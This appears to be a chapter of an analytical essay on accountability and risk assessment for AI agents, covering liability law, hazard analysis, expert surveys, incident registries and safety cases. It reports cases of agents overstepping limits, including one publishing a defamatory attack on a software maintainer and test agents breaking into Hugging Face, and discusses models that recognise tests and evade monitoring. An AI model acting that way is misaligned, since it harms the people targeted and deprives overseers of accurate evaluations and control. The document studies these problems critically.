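One way to correct a loss of control is to take the power back. Chan and colleagues argue that ceding decisions to agents is not inevitable, because people would have to choose to do so. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes clauses that automatically end a government's emergency use of AI, and independent boards that can withdraw its authority.

Such rules help only while somebody else can do the work. A bank that dismissed its loan officers five years ago can cancel its agent's authority in a minute, but it then has nobody to read the applications. Delegation is therefore easiest to revoke at the start, when there is least reason to do so. A bank could avoid this problem by keeping some loan officers in practice, but it would then have higher costs every year than a bank that did not.

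Another objection is that institutions and the public will push back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In these accounts, societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although history has many examples of strikes, bans, social movements and sudden reversals. People's interpretations of AI can also change how it develops, just as a rumour of insolvency can make a sound bank fail.

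Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this, arguing that when one institution tries to correct another, it may only move the problem. For example, if the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people are less poor, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to resist any rule that costs them a great deal, and AI-assisted policing to make protest less effective.

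This answers the claim that checks and balances will work automatically, but it does not show that they will fail. Jedlička is right that the scenario covers organised resistance in much less detail than the pressures for adoption. His own view is not reassuring either, because he expects major social conflict, possibly before the technology itself does much damage. Both sides argue from analogy, and neither can estimate how likely correction is. This uncertainty weakens the final premise most, because any successful correction would refute the "for good" part.

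Competition might also keep power dispersed, since several companies and countries are building capable agents and open-weight models follow some months behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that this would not be enough if growth kept accelerating. Suppose two countries follow the same path of growth, with one six months ahead. If each doubles its output every year, the leader is always 1.4 times as large as the follower. If AI instead speeds up growth so that the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, then three, then one and a half, the leader is still 1.4 times as large at month 12, but twice as large at month 18 and nearly five times as large at month 22.5.

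No economy could stay on such a path for long, and the follower might catch up by copying or buying the leader's technology. The example shows only that a lag of a few months, harmless in ordinary times, could become decisive if growth accelerated sharply.

Competition makes it harder for one group to control everything, but Kulveit and colleagues expect it to drive each organisation to hand more decisions to agents. A government that broke up the largest AI company might therefore reduce the danger of a seizure of power without slowing the gradual loss of influence, and might even speed it up.

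### What could be observed

Kulveit and colleagues propose watching labour's share of national income, because people who are paid for necessary work have a means of influence. They say the US share has been around 60% for over a century, so a large and lasting drop would stand out.

A fall in labour's share of income in 2026 or later would fit the argument, but it would be weak evidence that agents were the cause. Some measures of the US share were already falling before language models existed, and economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing dominance of a few large companies, among other causes. AI could also lower the share without any agent replacing a worker. If employees earn 50 of every 100 dollars and profits at chip makers and AI companies add 2 dollars to the total, labour's share falls to 49.0% even though nobody's pay has changed.

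One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, considers the data on productivity and labour inconclusive. The expert points instead to how much of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is now in its ten biggest companies, most of them AI companies. This is good evidence that wealth is concentrated, but it doesn't show that customers have lost control over their decisions, because share prices reflect what investors expect to earn.

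A more direct test would follow similar firms or industries before and after some of them adopted agents, and check whether labour's share of income fell further in those that did, although this would still measure income rather than control. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. A bank could start by using its own records to count how many loan decisions its staff overturned this year and how many they could still make themselves.

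## Who answers for what an agent does

Suppose the loan agent wrongly withdraws an offer and the applicant loses the house she was about to buy. Nobody at the bank ordered the withdrawal, the engineers who set up the agent did not expect it, and the company that trained the model has never heard of her. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would create a "responsibility gap", in which harm has occurred but nobody is to blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

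1. People are to blame for a harmful act only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Machines that learn sometimes do things that neither their makers nor their users could control or foresee.
3. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
4. So for some harmful acts, nobody is to blame.

Matthias saw only two options: stop using such machines, which he thought impractical, or live with the gap.

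The first premise is reasonable, but its implications depend on what people must foresee. We blame an owner who lets a bad-tempered dog run loose, even though the owner cannot predict when it will bite or whom. Likewise, the bank could not have predicted this withdrawal, but it could have foreseen that an agent with the power to withdraw offers would sometimes withdraw the wrong one.

The second premise leaves out the choices people made earlier. Somebody at the bank decided to use the agent and let it withdraw offers without a signature. Chan and colleagues cite the philosopher Trystan Goetze, who accepts that engineers are far removed from the consequences of their systems but still holds them accountable, however autonomous the systems are. The bank also profits from the agent, which is a good reason to make the bank compensate the applicant but a weaker reason to blame it, since careful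 companies make profits too.

Some of the gap remains, because control and knowledge may lie with different people. At PocketOS, Jer Crane could have removed the token that the agent misused but did not know everything the token allowed, while Railway knew what it allowed but not that an agent could read it. Each could have prevented the loss fairly easily, so it seems more accurate to blame both than neither. The case for a gap is strongest when everyone involved took reasonable care. Even then, the law can make somebody pay without proof of fault, as it often does for defective products.

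### Blaming the nearest person

The opposite mistake is to blame whoever was closest to the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. US safety investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but also criticised Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but Uber had designed her job, which was to monitor a car that rarely required her to intervene.

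A bank could create the same problem by requiring a loan officer to sign off on 400 of the agent's decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. The officer's signature would be on every bad decision, although nobody could read the files that fast.

Chan and colleagues avoid both mistakes by keeping agency and responsibility separate. On their view, saying that the agent chose to withdraw the offer describes how the harm came about but does not shift responsibility from the bank to the software. They compare the people behind an agent to employers, whom courts can hold liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They also want to examine economic incentives and company culture, not only individuals.

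The comparison with negligent hiring covers only cases where the employer is itself at fault for taking on someone it should have known was unfit. Courts can also make a blameless employer pay for wrongs that employees commit at work, but this normally requires the employee to have broken a legal duty, and software has no legal duties. A bank that chose both a clerk and an agent carefully might therefore have to pay for the clerk's careless error but not for the same error by the agent.

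### The maintainer and the anonymous operator

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes closing the proposal as routine. The project requires that a human understand any new code, and the maintainers had set this task aside to help beginners learn.

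The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. The agent had gone through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information, and it presented invented details as fact. It accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". The agent later apologised but left the post online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent. The technology site Ars Technica published an article about the affair containing AI-invented quotations attributed to him, then withdrew it.

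The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously, in an account that Shambaugh published and nobody has verified. The operator called the agent a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software, and reported telling it to find and fix bugs, run a blog and manage its own reminders. By this account, most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long, and when the agent reported a comment, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Afterwards, the operator told the agent only to "act more professional", and the agent kept running for six more days.

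A file named SOUL.md defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but contained no instruction to harm anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is the activity record, which shows the attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work. This makes a human pretending to be an agent unlikely, but it cannot rule out a short instruction from the operator. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more sceptical of such agents in general, noting that much of the activity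 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, clearly came from people.

### Dividing the responsibility

The operator bears the largest share of responsibility on any of these accounts. If the operator ordered the attack, this was misuse, and the operator is responsible much as an author would be. If not, the operator still gave an agent a public blog, told it to answer people without asking first and hardly supervised it. An offensive post about somebody was easy to foresee, although nobody could have predicted this particular one. The operator's six days of inaction are even harder to excuse, because by then the operator knew about the post.

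OpenClaw's developers have a smaller share of the responsibility. Their default SOUL.md encourages the agent to have opinions, to be resourceful before asking and to rewrite that file. They could have made the software hold every public post for approval by default. In their defence, they gave away a general-purpose tool, and the operator decided how to use it.

Assigning any share of the responsibility to the model's developer is hard because the operator switched between models from several providers, so no company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if someone asked through their websites. If a model wrote the post without resistance, its developer would deserve some criticism, but outsiders do not know which model wrote it.

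The agent did all of this through GitHub, the site where programmers share code. GitHub allows automated accounts, and the terms that took effect in April 2026 make the owner of such an account "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". But an individual only needs to give a valid email address, not a real name. GitHub can remove content that breaks its rules, so its share of the responsibility depends mainly on how it responds to complaints.

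Several people could therefore be blamed in this case, but Shambaugh had never dealt with the operator and had no way to find out who it was. He calls for rules that make operators liable, make agents traceable to their owners and require platforms to enforce both. Traceability matters most here, because a victim cannot sue an unknown person, however clear the law is.

The agent posted an objection to blaming the operator, arguing that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, whereas an operator can do little more than add a note to the agent's instructions. This is wrong, because an operator can also take away an agent's accounts or switch it off. After Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, its GitHub account became inactive.

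### Whom people blame

Judges and juries often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested this common sense in five online experiments with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it hacks bank accounts to do so. Participants rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so both could receive high scores.

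The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| What the AI decided | Causality: user | Causality: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the user ordered the hacking) | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The means | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The goal and the means | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants' judgments changed most when the AI chose the means. Letting it choose the goal as well did not significantly change their judgments of causality, although in that version the user had not asked for money. Participants seem to have cared most about who decided to break the law.

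The researchers then swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack the banks. Participants rated the person 92 for causality and the AI under 30. When the AI ordered the hacking and the person carried it out, participants still judged the person more harshly, so they treated obedience as more of an excuse for software than for a person.

In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, who had either skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants judged the developer an important cause in both cases. Including the developer lowered the user's scores but hardly changed the AI's.

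The fifth experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. When the AI had chosen the means, this description cut the user's causality score from 51 to 25, even though the user had done the same thing. This is the most troubling of the experiments for jury trials, because a company could perhaps make itself look less responsible simply by describing its agent as a long chain of components.

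All five experiments used versions of one fictional crime, and participants had nothing at stake. The results show how people assign blame but don't establish who deserves it, and an AI cannot pay the victims even if people give it a blame score of 74.

### What the law covers

*When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that nobody was quite sure. The law is clearer when a customer relies on a company's own software. Air Canada's chatbot falsely told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other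 courts, but its reasoning would apply just as well to an agent.

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, could extend this to contracts. Common law generally treats a program as its user's tool rather than as a legal agent. But nearly every US state has adopted a model law under which programs can make binding contracts without human review, so an offer from the loan agent could bind the bank.

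None of this helps a stranger such as Shambaugh. He would probably have to sue the operator for defamation and prove that the post made false statements of fact, not just insulting guesses about his motives. US federal law generally protects platforms such as GitHub from liability for what their users post.

Product liability depends on whether a product was defective, not on whether anyone was careless, so it could fill part of the responsibility gap. A new EU directive explicitly includes software and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It applies to injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not to a damaged reputation or the loss of purely business data, such as the data PocketOS lost. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, although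 in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed.

### California and the European Commission

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint directly answers Matthias's second premise by basing the company's wrongdoing on decisions it made before the attack. The state therefore does not have to show what the agents intended.

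California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair business practices, including misleading the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

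No court has ruled on these allegations. According to OpenAI's own report, staff knew of the agents' message board before the attack and advised against stopping the run, which supports one part of the state's case. The state still has to prove its separate claim that the company misled people.

California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of any improper gains, and up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would be

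80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That would mean little to OpenAI, so the orders could matter more. The total would be far higher if the court instead counted every person the company had misled.

The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' break-ins, and in early December it was "currently assessing" their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not yet opened a formal case. Unnamed sources expect formal proceedings in December or January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Fines could reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

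Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies at all. Some argue that its exemption for research covers the tests in which the agents escaped. If they are right, the Act does not apply to tests in which developers switch off safeguards to see what a model can do.

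## How such harms can be anticipated

Courts and regulators mostly act after an agent has done damage. Preventing the damage requires foreseeing it, but nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) point out in *The CASE Framework* that approving an agent's software is therefore not the same as approving everything it will do.

Abilities can also appear without anyone planning them. Chan and colleagues point out that developers trained language models to predict text and then found that the models could do arithmetic and learn a task from very few examples. Researchers later discovered that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt greatly improved a model's multi-step reasoning, which long tasks require. A company that had assessed the same model a month before this discovery would have underestimated its abilities.

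### Working back from the damage

Hazard analysis starts from what could be lost, which avoids the need to list actions. Suppose a company gives its staff an agent that books business travel. The agent reads calendars and email, stores passport numbers and pays with a company card. An analyst would first write down everything this access allows, including things nobody intends the agent to do. For example, an agent that can open a mailbox to find a booking confirmation may also be able to send messages from it.

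The analyst then asks who could stop the agent. If it rebooks a cancelled flight at three in the morning, the traveller is asleep, and the only effective check may be the card company's spending limit. Some mistakes can be undone if someone notices in time, such as buying a ticket with free cancellation for 24 hours, but nobody can take back a passport number that the agent has typed into a fake hotel website. The harm may also affect outsiders. An agent that reserves rooms at three hotels and cancels two at the last minute costs its own company nothing, but the hotels have turned other guests away.

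With firm limits in place, the analyst can calculate a worst case without predicting how it would come about. If the card company rejects any payment above $2,000 and allows 20 payments a day, and the finance department reviews the account once a week, the most the agent can spend before anyone looks is

$2,000 × 20 × 7 = $280,000

A daily review cuts this to $40,000. The figure is the same whether the agent misreads a date, games a target or follows a hijacker's instructions.

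*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) turns questions like these into a rubric. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including what it may do, which systems it reaches, how many people a failure would affect and whether its actions are reversible. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier, whatever its other scores. The booking agent would get a 3 for completing transactions and another for using other companies' systems. If an employee had to approve every payment, the first score would fall, but the agent would stay in the top tier because it would still use the airlines' systems. The company should therefore keep all twelve scores, since the tier alone would not reflect the improvement.

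The rubric is weaker on harms that arise from interactions among agents. Under ARC, a group of agents gets the highest tier of any member. Two shops' pricing agents could therefore get a modest rating, both individually and as a group, and still keep prices high together.

Hazard analysis also depends on knowing what the agent can reach. Jer Crane would have recorded the token at PocketOS as a way to manage web domains, and Anthropic would have recorded its security exercises as cut off from the internet. Both would have been wrong about their agents' access. An analyst can catch some of these errors by testing each permission on a copy of the system instead of trusting the permission's description.

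### Asking experts

Researchers often turn to expert judgement to anticipate harms that come from thousands of deployments together or have no precedent to study. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 people from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all three.

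The experts considered the 24 risks in the MIT taxonomy but rated severity only for those they knew well, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one. For each risk, they assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions. The table gives the average probability of the worst level, catastrophe, for five risks relevant to agents.

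| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive pressure to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

These numbers are alarming, but a financial loss of more than $100 billion would count as a "catastrophe", as would more than a million deaths. Equating the two thresholds implies that a life is worth $100,000, whereas US government departments typically use a figure above $10 million. A reader who pictures mass death will therefore overestimate the severity of what the experts predicted.

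An average can also hide disagreement. If five of six experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the sixth puts it at 97%, the average is 17%, a figure none of them believes. The real answers were less extreme, but the experts differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks with no historical record, such as conflicting goals. Some doubted that AI systems have goals. One expected many narrow agents to cause smaller economic and social damage, and another thought that by 2030 agents would be able to sustain sophisticated attacks on infrastructure.

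The researchers also warn against combining the averages as if the risks were independent, because the same events could cause several catastrophes at once. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those chances were independent and each exactly 10%, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

The panel may be too pessimistic overall. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks are probably more worried than their colleagues, and specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. But the panel may underestimate slow harms, because it is easier to imagine a cyberattack meeting a threshold than a gradual loss of skill doing so. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity but 8th when the experts chose their three greatest concerns.

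One participant worried that agents would "coordinate and exploit vulnerabilities faster than humans can intervene". About eight months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The match is striking, but hundreds of people wrote comments, so a reader could find one that fits almost any event. Expert judgement is more useful for identifying possible harms than for estimating how likely they are.

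### Tests that find nothing

Tests can show what a particular agent does, but they can miss rare harms. An agent with a 1% chance of doing harm on each task has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test runs without doing any, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A company that sees no harm in 300 runs can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1%. Over a million tasks, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 harmful ones. Chan and colleagues accordingly treat harm in a small study as a reason to investigate, but do not treat its absence as proof of safety.

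That calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use. Testing one agent may be a poor guide to how a group of agents behaves. Telukunta and colleagues cite experiments in which populations of 24 to 200 language-model agents developed shared conventions and collective biases that no individual agent had. Tests can also become too easy. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models can automate research have saturated, meaning the models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress.

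A more awkward problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but does harm in 5% of the runs it takes to be real. The measured rate is

0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 5% = 1%

In use, where the system believes everything is real, the rate would be 5%. More tests of the same kind would only make the company more confident in the wrong number. According to a summary on PulseAugur, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March and raised a concern that awareness of being tested could weaken Anthropic's assessments.

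One way around this is to have the agent decide real cases without putting its decisions into effect. The bank could run its loan agent alongside its officers for a month and compare their decisions. The files would be real, so the agent would have less reason to suspect a test, and the bank would learn how often the agent chose badly. It would not learn how applicants react to the agent's decisions, because none would have received its letters. To find that out, the bank would have to give the agent real authority over a small number of loans and expand that authority slowly.

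Tests are also useless if nobody acts on the results. OpenAI, for example, let its run continue after an alert had revealed the agents' message board.

### What incident records can and cannot show

One way to anticipate harms is to study incidents that have already happened. Kumar and colleagues compiled their Agent Incident Registry from 17 types of source, including security advisories, court records and news reports. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has at least one source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check did not measure how often two people working independently would agree.

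In 336 of the records, the system was generative (built on a model that produces text or other content) and the agent itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. This is a share of records and does not measure how often agents do harm. It also depends heavily on who publishes what. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. The share rises to 31% without that site and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

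Realised harm appears in 8% of the registry's records for assistants and 54% of those for fully autonomous systems. This gap is not clear evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because the groups also differ in how their incidents became public, and records from researchers seldom involve realised harm.

| Autonomy | Records | Real attacks and accidents | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
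| Asks for approval | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) |

The last two columns are nearly the same. The records for assistants contain little realised harm largely because most of them came from researchers.

Kumar and colleagues therefore calculated what the shares would be if every group had the same mix of disclosure routes. They weighted the rate of realised harm within each route by that route's share of the full catalogue. Across all 487 records, the result was 42% for assistants, 41% for systems that ask for approval, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones, which largely removes the steep rise. Applying the same weights to the 336 records gives about 35%, 41%, 33% and 43%, so the rise also disappears without the extra records.

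The adjusted figures are shaky too. Among the 336 records, the group that asks for approval contains one attack and one accident, both harmful, and 23 harmless disclosures. Attacks make up 22.6% of the full catalogue and accidents 18.9%, so the adjusted share is

1 × 0.226 + 1 × 0.189 ≈ 0.41

The whole result depends on two records. Also, if autonomous agents do cause more accidents, more of their records will be accidents, so holding the mix equal will remove part of the effect the calculation was supposed to find. The registry therefore cannot show whether autonomy makes harm more likely.

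To settle the matter, researchers would need to know how often people use each kind of agent. Suppose one agent causes 10 incidents in 1,000 tasks and another causes 40 in a million. A registry would contain four times as many records for the second, although its failure rate is 250 times lower. No registry built from public reports can correct for this, because companies rarely publish how many tasks their agents complete, and hardly anyone reports a safeguard that worked. NASA, which runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation safety, likewise warns that its reports cannot be used to work out how often problems occur.

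Incident records are more useful for finding gaps in tests. InjecAgent, a well-known test suite, combines 17 tools that a user's agent might call with 62 attacks, which makes 1,054 cases. In every one of them, an attacker has hidden an instruction in what a tool returns. The registry holds 92 failures with no attacker at all, including destructive commands and posts that nobody had asked for. An agent could pass all 1,054 cases and still delete a customer's database during routine maintenance. A developer could use the 92 records to write tests with ambiguous instructions, excessive permissions or a backup that fails. (The Carnegie Mellon study of 695 incidents could serve the same purpose for failures between agents and their users.)

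Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in making agents look dangerous. This could have affected which events they looked for and how they labelled them. But they refused to derive failure rates from the registry, which works against that interest, and outsiders can check the quotations.

### From forecast to decision

Forecasting harm is useful only if the forecast can change what someone does. Chan and colleagues suggest that society might agree on a threshold of agency and forbid systems above it in sectors such as energy, finance, health care and criminal justice. Such a rule is appealing because it is clear and applies before anyone gets hurt. But the threshold is hard to set, because there is no agreed measure of agency and the registry's figures do not show at what level of autonomy harm becomes more likely.

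A threshold is also a proxy that companies could game. If the law required a licence for agents that take more than 50 actions without human approval, a company could have an employee click an approval button after every 49 actions. A rule about consequences would be harder to evade, such as one barring any agent from making an irreversible payment above a set amount without a second signature. Regulators could enforce such a rule today, though it would not restrict agency in general.

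For the most capable models, some developers instead write a safety case, or something like one. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt at something similar in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models taking misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" by August 2026.

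A developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in the conclusion, so outside review is important. In May, METR (2026) found that the case on automated research risks in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, assessed the August claim about misalignment. METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

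METR agreed with the rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This makes a large practical difference. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause it (a 5% chance), inclined to cause it (20%) and able to get past the monitoring (30%). If the three are independent, the risk is

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.3%

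If a later model raises the first figure to 80% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 4.8%, sixteen times as high. The increase could be larger, because a more capable model would probably also be better at evading monitors. A safety case that depends on what a model cannot do therefore has to be redone for each more capable successor. Anthropic had already released newer models by the time METR's review of the July evidence appeared.
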